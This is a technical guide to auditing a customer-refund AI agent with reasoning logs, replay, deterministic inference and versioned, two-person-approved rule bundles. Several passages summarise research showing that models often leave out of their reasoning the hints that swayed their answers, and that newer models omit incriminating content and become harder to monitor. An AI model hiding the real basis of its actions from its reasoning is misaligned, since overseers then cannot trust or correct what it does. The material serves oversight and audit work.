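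In 2023, experiments showed that models could follow cues they never mentioned. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, six types of hint and 41,832 runs. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Across types of hint, the share was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was an answer that the model had supposedly given before. These figures are less certain than they appear, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

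A second analysis by Young (2026), *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the answer that a user sees. It covered 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where the text mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who kept only the visible answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. However, the method was a crude search for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can turn up by chance in long reasoning. Some models might also have given the same wrong answer without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that this is a general problem with such tests. The remedy is to compare with runs that have no hint.

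Explanations requested afterwards are no better as evidence. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. The answers were less useful to a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of misbehaviour, than the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

Other experiments change the reasoning itself. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small Qwen models puzzles that required two to six lookups in a list of invented facts. In one test, they changed the result the model had written for a step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The final answer changed to match the edit in 88.2% of cases. In the other test, they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations at that step, the numbers it computes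 as it processes each word. This changed the answer as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% at a random position. For a smaller model, replacing the activations at the step worked in only 54.8% of cases, and in about 30% on the longest puzzles. Tests that edit text therefore probably overstate how much a model relies on a written step.

The closest evidence on agents comes from Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They made 114 pairs of cases that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had the model Qwen3-8B reason about each case. When the model acted on its own reasoning, it never moved the locked file. When they gave it the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. When they edited only the sentences about the lock in the model's own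 reasoning, the action changed in one pair. The action seems to have followed the written plan and conclusion more than the statement about whether the file was locked.

An agent's reasoning text can cause an action, at least in small models on artificial tasks, but it can also omit what caused one. The shop has to test which of these is true for a particular refund.

### Reasoning text as a warning signal

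Reasoning text can be useful to a monitor even if it isn't fully faithful. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect something about an agent's behaviour, such as cheating, from the records available to it. OpenAI measured it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor with access to the reasoning did substantially better than one with only actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. This is the best argument for storing reasoning text when an operator can get it.

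Readers can still misjudge what they read. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models a piece of code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. The jury labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the main model tested, the jury's labels matched human labels 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. In their second study, a monitor could distinguish the cases where a hint had changed the answer. A simple rule that used only the final answer could too, so the reasoning may have added nothing.

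How much the reasoning text reveals also changes between model versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor, because it has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence that it is harder to monitor comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, which a refund agent would have no reason to do. OpenAI has promised to report monitorability results in future system cards as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy, so a shop can check them before it upgrades.

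Nearly all of these results concern full reasoning text. A company that uses a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google gets a summary at best, so the figures may not apply to its logs.

### Testing a stated reason

On 9 February a customer asks the shop for a $90 refund on a kettle that has stopped working. The agent refuses. Its reasoning reads: "The receipt is missing. The policy requires proof of purchase. Refuse." The request also contains a memory note about four earlier claims, which doesn't appear in the reasoning.

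A recorded replay serves the model and tool responses from the log, so it produces the same sentence of reasoning and the same refusal every time. That doesn't show what caused the refusal, because both come from the log and would match even if the receipt had played no part.

To find the cause, the shop needs live reruns, which call the model afresh. It changes the fact that the stated reason cites and sees whether the outcome moves. Because outcomes vary by chance, it runs each version many times. Here are two possible sets of results from 100 runs of each:

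| Version of the case | Refusals if the missing receipt was the cause | Refusals if the memory note was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92 | 92 |
| Receipt added | 12 | 88 |
| Photo of the kettle's box added | 91 | 93 |
| Memory note removed, receipt still missing | 90 | 15 |

The photo is a control. Without it, the drop to 12 might only mean that the agent is more generous to anyone who attaches a file.

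If *p* is the refusal rate for the unchanged case, *q* the rate with a receipt and *n* the number of runs of each, the effect of the receipt is *p* − *q*, with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

This is about 4 percentage points in both columns. The effect in the first column is 80 points, far too large to be chance. The effect in the second is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 12, so there is no clear sign that the receipt mattered there.

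Refusals might also stay near 92 whichever single thing the shop changes. The missing receipt and the note might each be enough to cause a refusal, so changing only one would still leave a reason to refuse. The shop should then add the receipt and remove the note together before concluding that neither matters.

The model has to produce new reasoning in every run. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, changing the facts while keeping the old reasoning changed the action in at most two pairs. If the shop adds a receipt but leaves in the old reasoning, "The receipt is missing... Refuse", it will probably get another refusal and wrongly conclude that receipts don't matter.

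This test shows whether the missing receipt affected the decision. To test separately whether the written sentence did, the shop would keep the case the same and edit the text. It would change the sentence to "The receipt is attached", delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the later text stayed, the old conclusion, "Refuse", could decide the outcome by itself.

Only an operator with access to the full text of the reasoning can run that second test. Anthropic ignores any text that an operator inserts into a reasoning block it returned empty, and on its newest models a change to an earlier message can make the request fail. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops a reasoning item if someone has edited what came before it, which could spoil the first test too. If the shop edits an order lookup halfway through a logged conversation, the model sees a new fact but may also lose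 its earlier reasoning, and either could change the outcome. Starting again from the customer's first message and having the tools return the altered facts is safer.

### What reasoning adds to drift detection

Running this test on every refund would take too many resources, but the shop can easily count the reasons the agent gives. Suppose someone adds a line about fraud to the system prompt. The shop reruns January's cases and gets the same refusals, but the share that cite a missing receipt has risen from 10% to 40%, and fewer cite the 30-day limit. The outcomes match because most of January's late claims also lacked a receipt. A customer who claims within 30 days but has no receipt may now get a different answer than before. *Recursive Governance* warned of this kind of hidden shift, and here the shop has a chance to catch it in the reasoning text before the outcomes change.

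The count can mislead when the model has changed. Let *r* be the share of refusals caused by a missing receipt, and *a* the share of those in which the reasoning mentions it. If the reasoning mentions receipts in no other refusals, the share of all refusals that cite one is *r* × *a*. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8, that is 40%. It falls to 20% if missing receipts cause only a quarter of refusals (*r* = 0.25), and also if *r* stays at 0.5 but a new model mentions them half as often (*a* = 0.4). Young's results show that *a* can differ this much between models. The count is therefore most informative when the model and its reasoning settings have stayed the same and only the rules or the classifier have changed. After a model update, it is better used to pick cases for the receipt test.

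The rate at which the agent consults the policy is stronger evidence if each consultation is a tool call. Suppose the shop takes the returns policy out of the prompt and gives the agent a tool to look it up. If the agent goes from looking up the policy in 95% of requests to 60%, it is deciding more cases without reading the policy, regardless of what it writes in its reasoning.

### When only the display has changed

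A provider can change the reasoning that appears in a log without changing the agent's decisions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Summaries were then on by default in Claude Opus 4.6 but off by default in 4.7. A shop that upgraded between those versions without changing its settings would see mentions of the returns policy in its logged reasoning drop to zero. Anthropic also said in its 2025 documentation, *Extended thinking*, that the way it summarizes reasoning was subject to change. Because a separate model writes the summaries, their wording could change while the model that makes the decisions stays the same.

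Sometimes the reasoning text stops arriving. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that one way of calling Gemini 3 Pro Preview suddenly stopped returning summaries for requests that used to produce them, while another way still returned them.

To distinguish such changes from drift, the log should record the type of reasoning text, the display setting and whether the field was empty. The shop should count an empty field as missing data, not as a decision that ignored the policy. For example, 400 of 1,000 records might mention the policy in January, and only 200 of 1,000 in March. If 500 of the March records have no reasoning text, the rate among readable records is still 40%. The shop can rerun January's cases on March's version. If the flip rate is no higher than the noise floor and the number of reasoning tokens is about the same, the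 most likely explanation is a change in display or style.

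## Ways to replay an action and what each guarantees

Every replay runs some parts of the agent again and takes the rest from the log, so it can detect a change only in the parts that run. If a shop reruns its rule checks but takes the fraud scores from the log, it will get the same results whether or not the vendor of its fraud classifier has retrained it.

The table lists six kinds of replay, starting with the one that reruns the least.

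| Kind of replay | What runs again | What the shop must have kept | What a match shows | What a mismatch can mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Nothing | Any log entries | The entries fit together | A missing or false entry, or a broken rule |
| Re-evaluating the rules | The rule checks | The rule bundle and every input to each check, including the date | These rules give the logged result | The harness used another bundle, misapplied this one or used an unlogged input |
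| Re-scoring | The classifier | The classifier's full input and a copy of the version that ran | This version gives the logged score | A wrong version label, an incomplete input or a rounding difference |
| Recorded replay | The harness, including its rule checks | Every request and response, in order | The record is complete enough to rerun, and the harness still behaves as it did | A changed harness or rule bundle, or a value missing from the log |
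| Live rerun | The harness and the model | Full requests and settings, plus the tool results | The model can still produce this outcome | Chance, a changed model or changed tool data |
| Substituted replay | A new version of one component, and whatever depends on it | All of the above | The new version treated this case the same way, at least once | The new version treats the case differently, or chance |

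### Checks without the language model

Some errors are clear from the record without replaying the action. For example, the record might show that the agent paid $350 without approval when the limit was $200.

To re-evaluate the rules for the lamp refund, the shop loads the bundle with the logged hash and gives it the logged values of 8 days since delivery, a $180 refund and a score of 0.7800. The bundle should return "pay without a person". If it returns "send to a person", the harness may have applied a different bundle from the one it logged. A match doesn't show that the score or the amount was right, because both came from the log. This check takes almost no computing, so the shop can run it on all of January's 1,000 requests.

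Re-scoring tests whether the logged score can be reproduced. The shop gives the logged input (account age, number of claims, order value and message) to its saved copy of fraud-11 and expects 0.7800. A result of 0.7801 is probably a rounding difference, which matters only if it moves a case across the threshold. If only the vendor has the classifier, the shop has to call the vendor's "fraud-11" again, and a clear mismatch might mean the vendor has changed the classifier without changing its name.

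### Recorded replay step by step

ActiveGraph, the system that Nakajima describes, shows how recorded replay works. Applied to the lamp refund, its strict mode would go through these steps:

1. The harness starts from the customer's message and builds its first model request, as it did in January.
2. The replay software computes a hash of the whole request and looks for that hash in the log.
3. It finds the stored reply, "look up order 77102", and returns it without calling the model.
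4. The harness acts on the reply and requests the order, and the software returns the stored order in the same way.
5. The software compares each new event with the event at the same place in the log. At the first difference it stops and reports which event differed.

If the harness reads today's date instead of the logged date, the replay stops at the rule check and the error points to the faulty entry.

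ActiveGraph requires code to read the clock, draw random numbers and contact outside services only through the recorded channels. Nothing enforces this rule in advance, so code that breaks it runs normally the first time. Strict replay exposes the violation later.

ActiveGraph also has a permissive mode, which is the default when someone loads an old run. It returns stored responses where the hashes match and makes fresh calls where they don't. Suppose someone has edited the system prompt since January. Every model request now has a different hash, so strict replay stops at the first one. Permissive replay calls March's model instead and mixes its responses with January's tool results. That can be useful for exploring, but it doesn't show that the record is complete, and a clock-reading fault can pass unnoticed.

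Nakajima's demonstration produced 671 events with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs gave byte-identical logs. Prepared files supplied all the model and tool responses, so this shows that the replay machinery is repeatable, but not that a log from a live agent would be complete.

Looking up responses by hash alone can return the wrong one. The two attempts at the lamp payment had identical arguments, and therefore the same hash, but different results, so the replay must also use the order of the calls. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a replay system that checks both the position and the content of each request before it returns a stored response.

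Recorded replay by itself can't detect a changed model, because it never runs the model. If the provider replaces the model on 1 March, every January case will still replay perfectly on 12 March. Recorded replay also can't detect a changed classifier when the classifier's scores come from the log. Successful recorded replays are therefore good evidence about the records and the harness, but they don't show whether the model or classifier has stayed the same.

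### Stopping without paying twice

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes an open-source recorder for agents with five replay modes, only two of which run anything:

- Forensic mode displays the record.
- Semantic mode scores the recorded responses by the similarity of their text, despite its name.
- Exact mode only reports whether a record is eligible for an exact rerun. It requires a fixed software environment and a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, for every model call.
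- Mocked mode is recorded replay. It runs the original command again with stored model responses and, where the record holds them, stored tool results.
- Intervention mode, which is experimental, changes a recorded response to see what would have followed. A changed model response reaches the rerunning agent, but a changed tool response appears only in the output file.

Someone who reads "exact" in a report should therefore check whether anything ran.

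By default, mocked mode stops with an error after any of three divergences: a model call with no stored response, a tool call that matches nothing in the log, or a stored response that the replay never used. The third catches skipped steps. If a new version of the harness skips the fraud check for regular customers, every request it makes may be in the log, but the fraud score stored in January goes unused.

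An operator can tell NovaFabric to continue after a divergence, and it will still record each one. It then needs a way to decide which tools may run for real. NovaFabric sorts any call that it can't answer from the log by the kind of change the call could make:

| Class of side effect | Example from the shop | When it may run in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Adding up the prices in an order | Always |
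| Read-only | Looking up an order | If the operator allows reading |
| Write, whether or not repeating it is harmless | Marking an order as refunded, or adding a line to its history | If the operator allows changes to data |
| External side effect | Paying a refund or emailing a customer | If the operator allows external effects |
| Unknown | A tool that nobody has classified | If the operator allows unknown effects |

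The operator can also forbid a particular tool, and no general permission overrides that.

A complete recorded replay of the lamp refund can't pay the customer again, because the payment result comes from the log. If the replay diverges, however, it could make a real payment. A new model might propose a $170 refund, which has no result in the log, and a harness that doesn't block unrecorded calls would send it. NovaFabric's rules block the payment unless the operator has allowed external effects.

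These rules apply only to calls that go through NovaFabric. During a replay, NovaFabric reports network connections but doesn't block them, so code that contacts the payment company directly could still move money. The shop should run replays without its real payment password, using a test account if it needs the payment tool to respond.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Live reruns of an unchanged model can give different answers even at temperature zero. At that setting the model always picks the most probable next token, but the probabilities it computes vary slightly between runs.

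Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the computer rounds away the 0.1 when adding it to such a large number. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies changing batch sizes as the main cause of nondeterminism. A server handles several customers' requests together as a batch, and the batch size varies with demand. The small graphics processor (GPU) programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The refund agent's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. A common earlier explanation was that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order.

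The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Once two answers differ by one token, the model is continuing different texts, so the answers usually diverge further.

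Most of these differences would not change a refund decision, but they could when the model is nearly undecided. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) measured token probabilities on four small models while varying the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. If the model gives "full refund" a probability of 0.99, a rerun will almost certainly produce the same decision. If it gives "full refund" 0.51 and "partial refund" 0.49, a busy server may be enough to change the decision.

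### Making live reruns repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels also slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

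Later work has reduced the slowdown from deterministic inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average of about 34% for SGLang, a program for serving models. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so reruns can match even above temperature zero. The refund agent runs at a temperature of 0.2, so it would need this feature.

A remaining drawback is that every request in a batch slows down, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, avoid this by checking the answer after the fact. Their system generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, which fixes the order of the additions. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the recomputed token at that point and continues from there. Only requests that ask for repeatability go through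 the check. With 11 requests running at once, one of which needed a repeatable answer, the rates were:

| Mode | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Normal SGLang | 931 |
| SGLang with batch-invariant kernels | 415 |
| LLM-42 | 911 |

Another approach is to keep the batch the same shape without changing the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) reports a delay of 32.6 milliseconds this way, compared with 19.4 for normal operation and 88.4 for batch-invariant kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) reports a delay only 5.4% to 6.9% above normal on two Qwen models. Since the shop would use repeatable mode mainly for replays, which nobody is waiting for, even the slower methods would probably be fast enough.

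Exact replay requires holding more than batch size fixed. Thinking Machines Lab warns that results may differ between GPU types and software versions. They can also change with the number of GPUs that share the model, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* solves with additional kernels. A team that wants to rerun January's cases exactly must therefore keep January's model weights and serving software, and record the hardware.

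All of these methods are for people who run the model themselves. vLLM, another serving program, offers batch invariance in beta, and its *Batch Invariance* documentation explains how to turn it on. A customer of a hosted model can't choose the kernels or control the batch. Setting a seed doesn't solve this, because it fixes only the random choice of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a seed usually can't remove variation from the provider's servers.

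If an operator has fixed the weights, software, hardware and seed, a different answer to the same request means something in that setup has changed. The refund shop rents its model, so a single different answer may be chance. It has to rerun cases several times and compare how often the decision changes with how often it would change by chance alone.

Making answers repeatable also doesn't make close decisions less sensitive to small changes. If two options score 0.51 and 0.49, an unchanged system will choose the same one every time, but correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt may change the result.

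### Swapping one component

Substituted replay reruns a logged case with a new version of one component. Events before that component runs can come from the log. ActiveGraph calls this a fork, which copies the events up to a chosen point and continues live from there. If someone changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the earlier steps need no new model calls.

Keeping the earlier steps fixed also removes some of the chance variation. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failures from multi-agent systems and tried to reproduce them with the same model at temperature zero. Rerunning from the start reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. When SymTrace replayed the steps before a chosen point and let the agents continue live from there, the rate rose to 81%. It stayed below 100% because the live steps still vary.

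What a test runs live determines what it can find. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) tested this with six simulated incidents. In one, an agent mistook the order number for the refund amount, which would have meant refunding $77,102 for the lamp. The fix was a cap in the payment tool. They then made 192 small alterations to the fixed tools, such as changing a "greater than" to a "less than", and checked which ones a test would catch. A test that took every response from the log caught none, because the altered code never ran. A test that took the first model call from the log and ran the tool live caught 51, including every alteration that let the unsafe action through.

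Of the 141 other alterations that went undetected, 110 couldn't have been caught with these recordings, because the recorded case never reached the altered code or the alteration didn't change its result. Replaying a refund tests only the rules that refund triggers. The incidents were also small, and a fixed program stood in for the model, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method would work with a real model, whose output varies.

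For the refund agent, the classifier is easier to swap than the model. The classifier runs after the model has proposed an amount, so the shop can score the logged input with the new version and apply the logged rules. If the lamp's score rises from 0.78 to 0.83, the replay ends at "send to a person". This shows the effect of the new classifier, though not what that person would have decided. A new model runs from the first step and may depart from the log immediately.

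### When the agent asks something new

Suppose the new model asks the courier for a delivery photo before deciding on the lamp. January's agent never asked for one, so the log holds no photo, and the replay can no longer follow it from that point. *Replayable Financial Agents* argues more generally that a list of stored responses isn't enough for such a test, and that the experimenter must decide in advance how to handle calls that have no stored response.

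The same paper shows how often agents take a different route even when nobody has changed anything. Its agents handled up to 50 invented cases per task, either judging alerts about suspicious transactions or dealing with errors in financial data. Each case ran three times on hosted models and eight times on local ones. The table gives the share of cases in which all the runs agreed:

| Model and task | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
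|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4, data errors (25 cases) | 64% | 36% | 20% |

For replay, the middle column matters more than the last one. If an agent makes the same lookups in a different order, software that searches the log by content can still find the answers. But in 44% of data-error cases, Claude Sonnet 4 used a tool in one run that it didn't use in another. In one case, a negative trade price, all three runs quarantined the record, but only the first also escalated to a person. Replaying the first run against the log of either other run would have required a response that the log didn't contain.

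These figures compare only tool names. A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), also compared arguments and results, using GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs of a case gave its most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed its most common path. Some differences were only in wording, such as the reason an agent gave for calling in a person. Others changed what the agent learned. In one case, two similar search phrases went to the same tool, and one found nothing while the other found a record of 50 earlier cases.

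The shop can handle an unmatched call in three ways. It can stop the replay, invent an answer or call the real tool.

**Stopping** the replay ensures that the agent never sees invented evidence. But replays stop because the agent behaved differently, so leaving out the stopped cases biases the result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replayed cases stop and 900 finish, and that 20 of the finished cases flip. The flip rate among finished cases is 2.2%. The rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the stopped cases would have flipped, to 12%, if all of them would have. The shop should report the stopped cases separately.

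**Simulating** tool responses keeps the replay going. *Firefly* (2026), a system for producing training data for agents, searches a store of real tool responses. If a language model judges that a new call means the same as a stored one, the agent gets the stored response. If only a minor detail differs, the model adapts the response, and if no stored response fits, the agent gets an error. About 79% of the responses the agent received were exact copies of real ones. The main weakness is that the model can wrongly judge two calls to mean the same. A simulator could easily have treated Khatchadourian's two search phrases as equivalent and given the agent 50 earlier cases that the real tool would not have found.

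A simulator produces more realistic tool responses when it has more information. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes rerunning 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions with a newer model while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI gave the simulator the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to other sources. When a judge tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones, the rate at which simulated sessions passed as real rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing.

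A realistic simulation can still be wrong about a particular case. For example, a simulated courier could return a believable photo of an undamaged lamp, and the agent would refuse a refund based on a photo that no real courier took.

Rerunning a model on its own past cases is a good way to measure how much error the replay environment adds. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reran GPT-5.4 on its past conversations and compared its behaviour with what it had originally done. Since the model and the conversations were the same, differences beyond chance had to come from the environment, which was the main source of their largest errors. In their worst forecast, they expected the model to misuse its browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. The shop can run January's version on January's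 cases with the simulator and attribute any flips above the noise floor to the simulator.

**Calling the real tool** returns data from the day of the replay, not the day of the original action. If the shop replays the lamp case in March and looks up order 77102, the order now shows a refund of $180 on 12 January. A sensible agent would refuse to pay again, and the result would look like drift. The shop can avoid this by querying a copy of the data as it stood on 12 January. If its order system is event-sourced, it can rebuild that copy from its own events. This works for lookups, but for payments and emails the shop should use a test account or stop the replay.

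A reasonable policy for the shop is to use the stored response when the call matches exactly, query a dated copy for any new lookup, and otherwise stop and count the case as unresolved. Simulation is better for finding cases to examine more closely than for deciding whether a case has flipped.

The shop can also avoid the problem by testing one step at a time. It gives the new model the exact context that the old model had before each of its three replies in the lamp case, and compares only the next action. Every context comes from the log, so the replay never needs a response that the log lacks. OpenAI's simulations work this way, generating one new response per conversation, and early trials with several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The method can mislead for a refund, though, because the third context includes the old model's blocked attempt to refund $195, a mistake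 that the new model might never have made.

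## Versioning and approving changes to models, classifiers and rules

Replay compares two versions of an agent, so the organization running the agent needs to know exactly which parts made up each version and who approved them.

### What needs a version

Most teams keep their code under version control, but much of an agent's behaviour depends on things outside the code. The social network X has published roughly 615,000 lines of code from its recommendation system. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), even someone who read all of it would miss most of what drives the behaviour users see, because the release leaves out weights, thresholds, experiment settings and prompts.

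For the refund agent, each of these parts needs a version:

| Part | A change that calls for a new version |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The provider moves "shop-model" to a newer release |
| Classifier weights | The vendor retrains fraud-11 |
| Threshold | 0.80 becomes 0.75 |
| Label definitions | "Fraud" starts to include customers who return worn clothes |
| System prompt | Someone adds "keep answers short" |
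| Policy rules | The time limit for claims falls from 30 days to 14 |
| Tool descriptions | "Pays part of the price" becomes "Pays part of the price, which most customers accept" |
| Default settings | The temperature rises from 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Feature flags (switches that turn a behaviour on or off without new code) | A trial of instant refunds goes from 5% of customers to 50% |

The model and the classifier have their own versions, as does the harness. The other parts belong in the rule bundle.

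Tool descriptions are easy to leave out of version control because they look like documentation. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. About 58% of the words they classified concerned tools and protocols, and about 5% concerned safety policy. They also compared five system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude with leaked versions of the same prompts. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra text was about tools. These figures are rough because nobody can confirm that the leaked texts are accurate, and the program that classified the text got only 35 of 48 sample passages right. Even so, an organisation that versioned only the general instructions in its system prompt could miss most of the standing text its model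 reads.

### One identifier for the whole bundle

A hash over the whole bundle gives it a single identifier. The harness hashes each part, lists the names and hashes in a fixed order, and then hashes the list:

*B* = H(*n*₁, H(*p*₁), *n*₂, H(*p*₂), …)

Here H is the hash function, *p*₁ is the content of the first part and *n*₁ is its name. If the shop keeps the list as well as *B*, it can compare two lists to see which part changed.

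The list must include file names because renaming a file can change where its rules apply. NovaFabric, the open-source recorder described earlier, did not include file names in the hash over its own records until a 2026 release.

The harness should also write the settings in a standard form before hashing them. Otherwise, saving the same settings in a different order, or writing 0.8 instead of 0.80, would change the hash and cause a false alarm. The internet specification RFC 8785 defines such a form for JSON, a common data format.

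The harness should compute *B* from the settings it's using, after it has applied every override and feature flag, because these settings may differ from the file in the repository. For instance, the support manager might have raised the refund limit from $200 to $500 on an admin page that overrides the file. The file would be unchanged and its hash would still match the approved version, but the agent would apply the $500 limit.

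The bundle holds only the prompt template. It leaves out details of a single request, such as the customer's message and the date, because they would give every request a different hash.

### How to approve a change

Suppose the shop's fraud team wants to lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75. A sound procedure has seven steps:

1. The proposer writes down the change, the reason for it and the effect they expect.
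2. The version control software shows the difference in readable form: "fraud threshold: 0.80 → 0.75".
3. The proposer attaches test results from logged cases. January's stored scores show that 180 requests would have gone to a person instead of 150.
4. A second person approves that exact difference. If the proposer edits it afterwards, the approval no longer counts.
5. The release software builds the bundle, computes its hash, signs it and adds it to the list of approved bundles. The digital signature lets anyone check which key approved this exact content.
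6. The harness uses the new bundle for 10% of customers, and later for everyone.
7. The shop keeps the old bundle ready so that it can restore it quickly.

Stating the purpose of a change is a first step that is easy to skimp on, but without it nobody can judge later whether the change did what its proposer wanted. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes that public bodies record who wrote each prompt and what value it is meant to serve, such as accessibility or safety. They would also record the reason for accepting each change and link each output to the exact prompt version.

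Approvers can review changes to numbers and short texts by reading the difference between versions. For a retrained classifier, that difference is a long list of changed weights, which doesn't help the approver, so they have to rely on the test results. Changes to long prompts are also hard to review. Patsakis and colleagues found that thousands of words could change between one version of a prompt and the next, more than an approver can review line by line. It's better to propose a few small changes than one large one.

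During the gradual rollout, two approved bundles run at once. The harness should assign each customer to one of them, so that someone who writes twice about the same lamp doesn't get two different policies.

### Two-person approval in NovaFabric

Requiring a second person to approve a change doesn't help if one person can pose as two. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes how NovaFabric tries to prevent this when someone moves a new version of a prompt or other component into production.

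A new version can enter the system only with the status "development". To move it into production, one person signs a proposal and another signs an approval. NovaFabric checks each signature against the operator's list, which links each key to a named person and a role. It rejects the change if both keys belong to the same person. If the signatures pass, it applies the operator's written policies and checks the version's test scores. Then it moves the version into production and logs the outcome.

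The list of keys matters because a related feature, which protects version labels, used to create a new key for any name it hadn't seen before. One person could therefore approve their own change by typing a second name. A release in autumn 2026 fixed this.

A valid approval proves that the holders of two listed keys signed the same proposal, but not that the second person read it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that it doesn't help if one person holds both keys or can edit the list. The policy check depends on a separate program, Open Policy Agent. If it isn't installed, NovaFabric gives a warning and lets requests through, except when one person tries to put a version straight into production. Someone auditing the shop should ask to see the list of keys, find out who can change it, and confirm that Open Policy Agent was running.

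### Comparing hashes with the approved list

Two-person approval covers changes that go through the approval system. To find changes that went around it, the shop can compare the bundle hash in every decision record with the list of approved bundles. This is the simplest check for rule drift, and it needs no statistics. Let *b* be the bundle hash in a record, *t* the time of the decision and *A*(*t*) the set of bundles approved for use at that time. The check flags the record if

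*b* ∉ *A*(*t*)

If the hashing works properly and the list is complete, a single unmatched hash shows that the agent ran under rules that nobody had approved for that time, so there is no noise floor to estimate. Because the check includes the time, it also catches a server that keeps using an old bundle after the shop has withdrawn it.

Suppose the support manager's forgotten $500 limit took effect late on 31 January. The shop runs the check for the first time on 16 February:

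| Bundle hash | First used | Last used | Decision records | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4be1… | 1 January | 31 January | 1,000 | Yes, on 11 December |
| c93f… | 1 February | 16 February | 540 | No |

The shop compares the two bundles and finds one difference, "amount limit: $200 → $500". It then searches the 540 records for refunds that the change affected and finds 54 above $200. Eight of these were above $500 and another three had a fraud score of at least 0.80, so those 11 went to a person anyway. The agent paid the other 43, including the $350 refund described earlier, without the check that the approved rules required.

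If the shop had run the check every night, it would have found the edit on 1 February, after about 34 requests and perhaps three unchecked refunds.

AWS recommends a similar check that takes regular snapshots of each environment's settings and looks for differences that no approved change explains. A nightly snapshot would also have caught the manager's edit, but it would miss a limit raised at 9 a.m. and restored at 5 p.m. The decision records from those eight hours would still contain the unapproved hash.

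The harness could also run the check before each decision and block any unapproved bundle. A mistake in the approved list would then stop every refund, so it would be safer to send requests to a person until someone fixes the problem.

### The Grok edits of 2025

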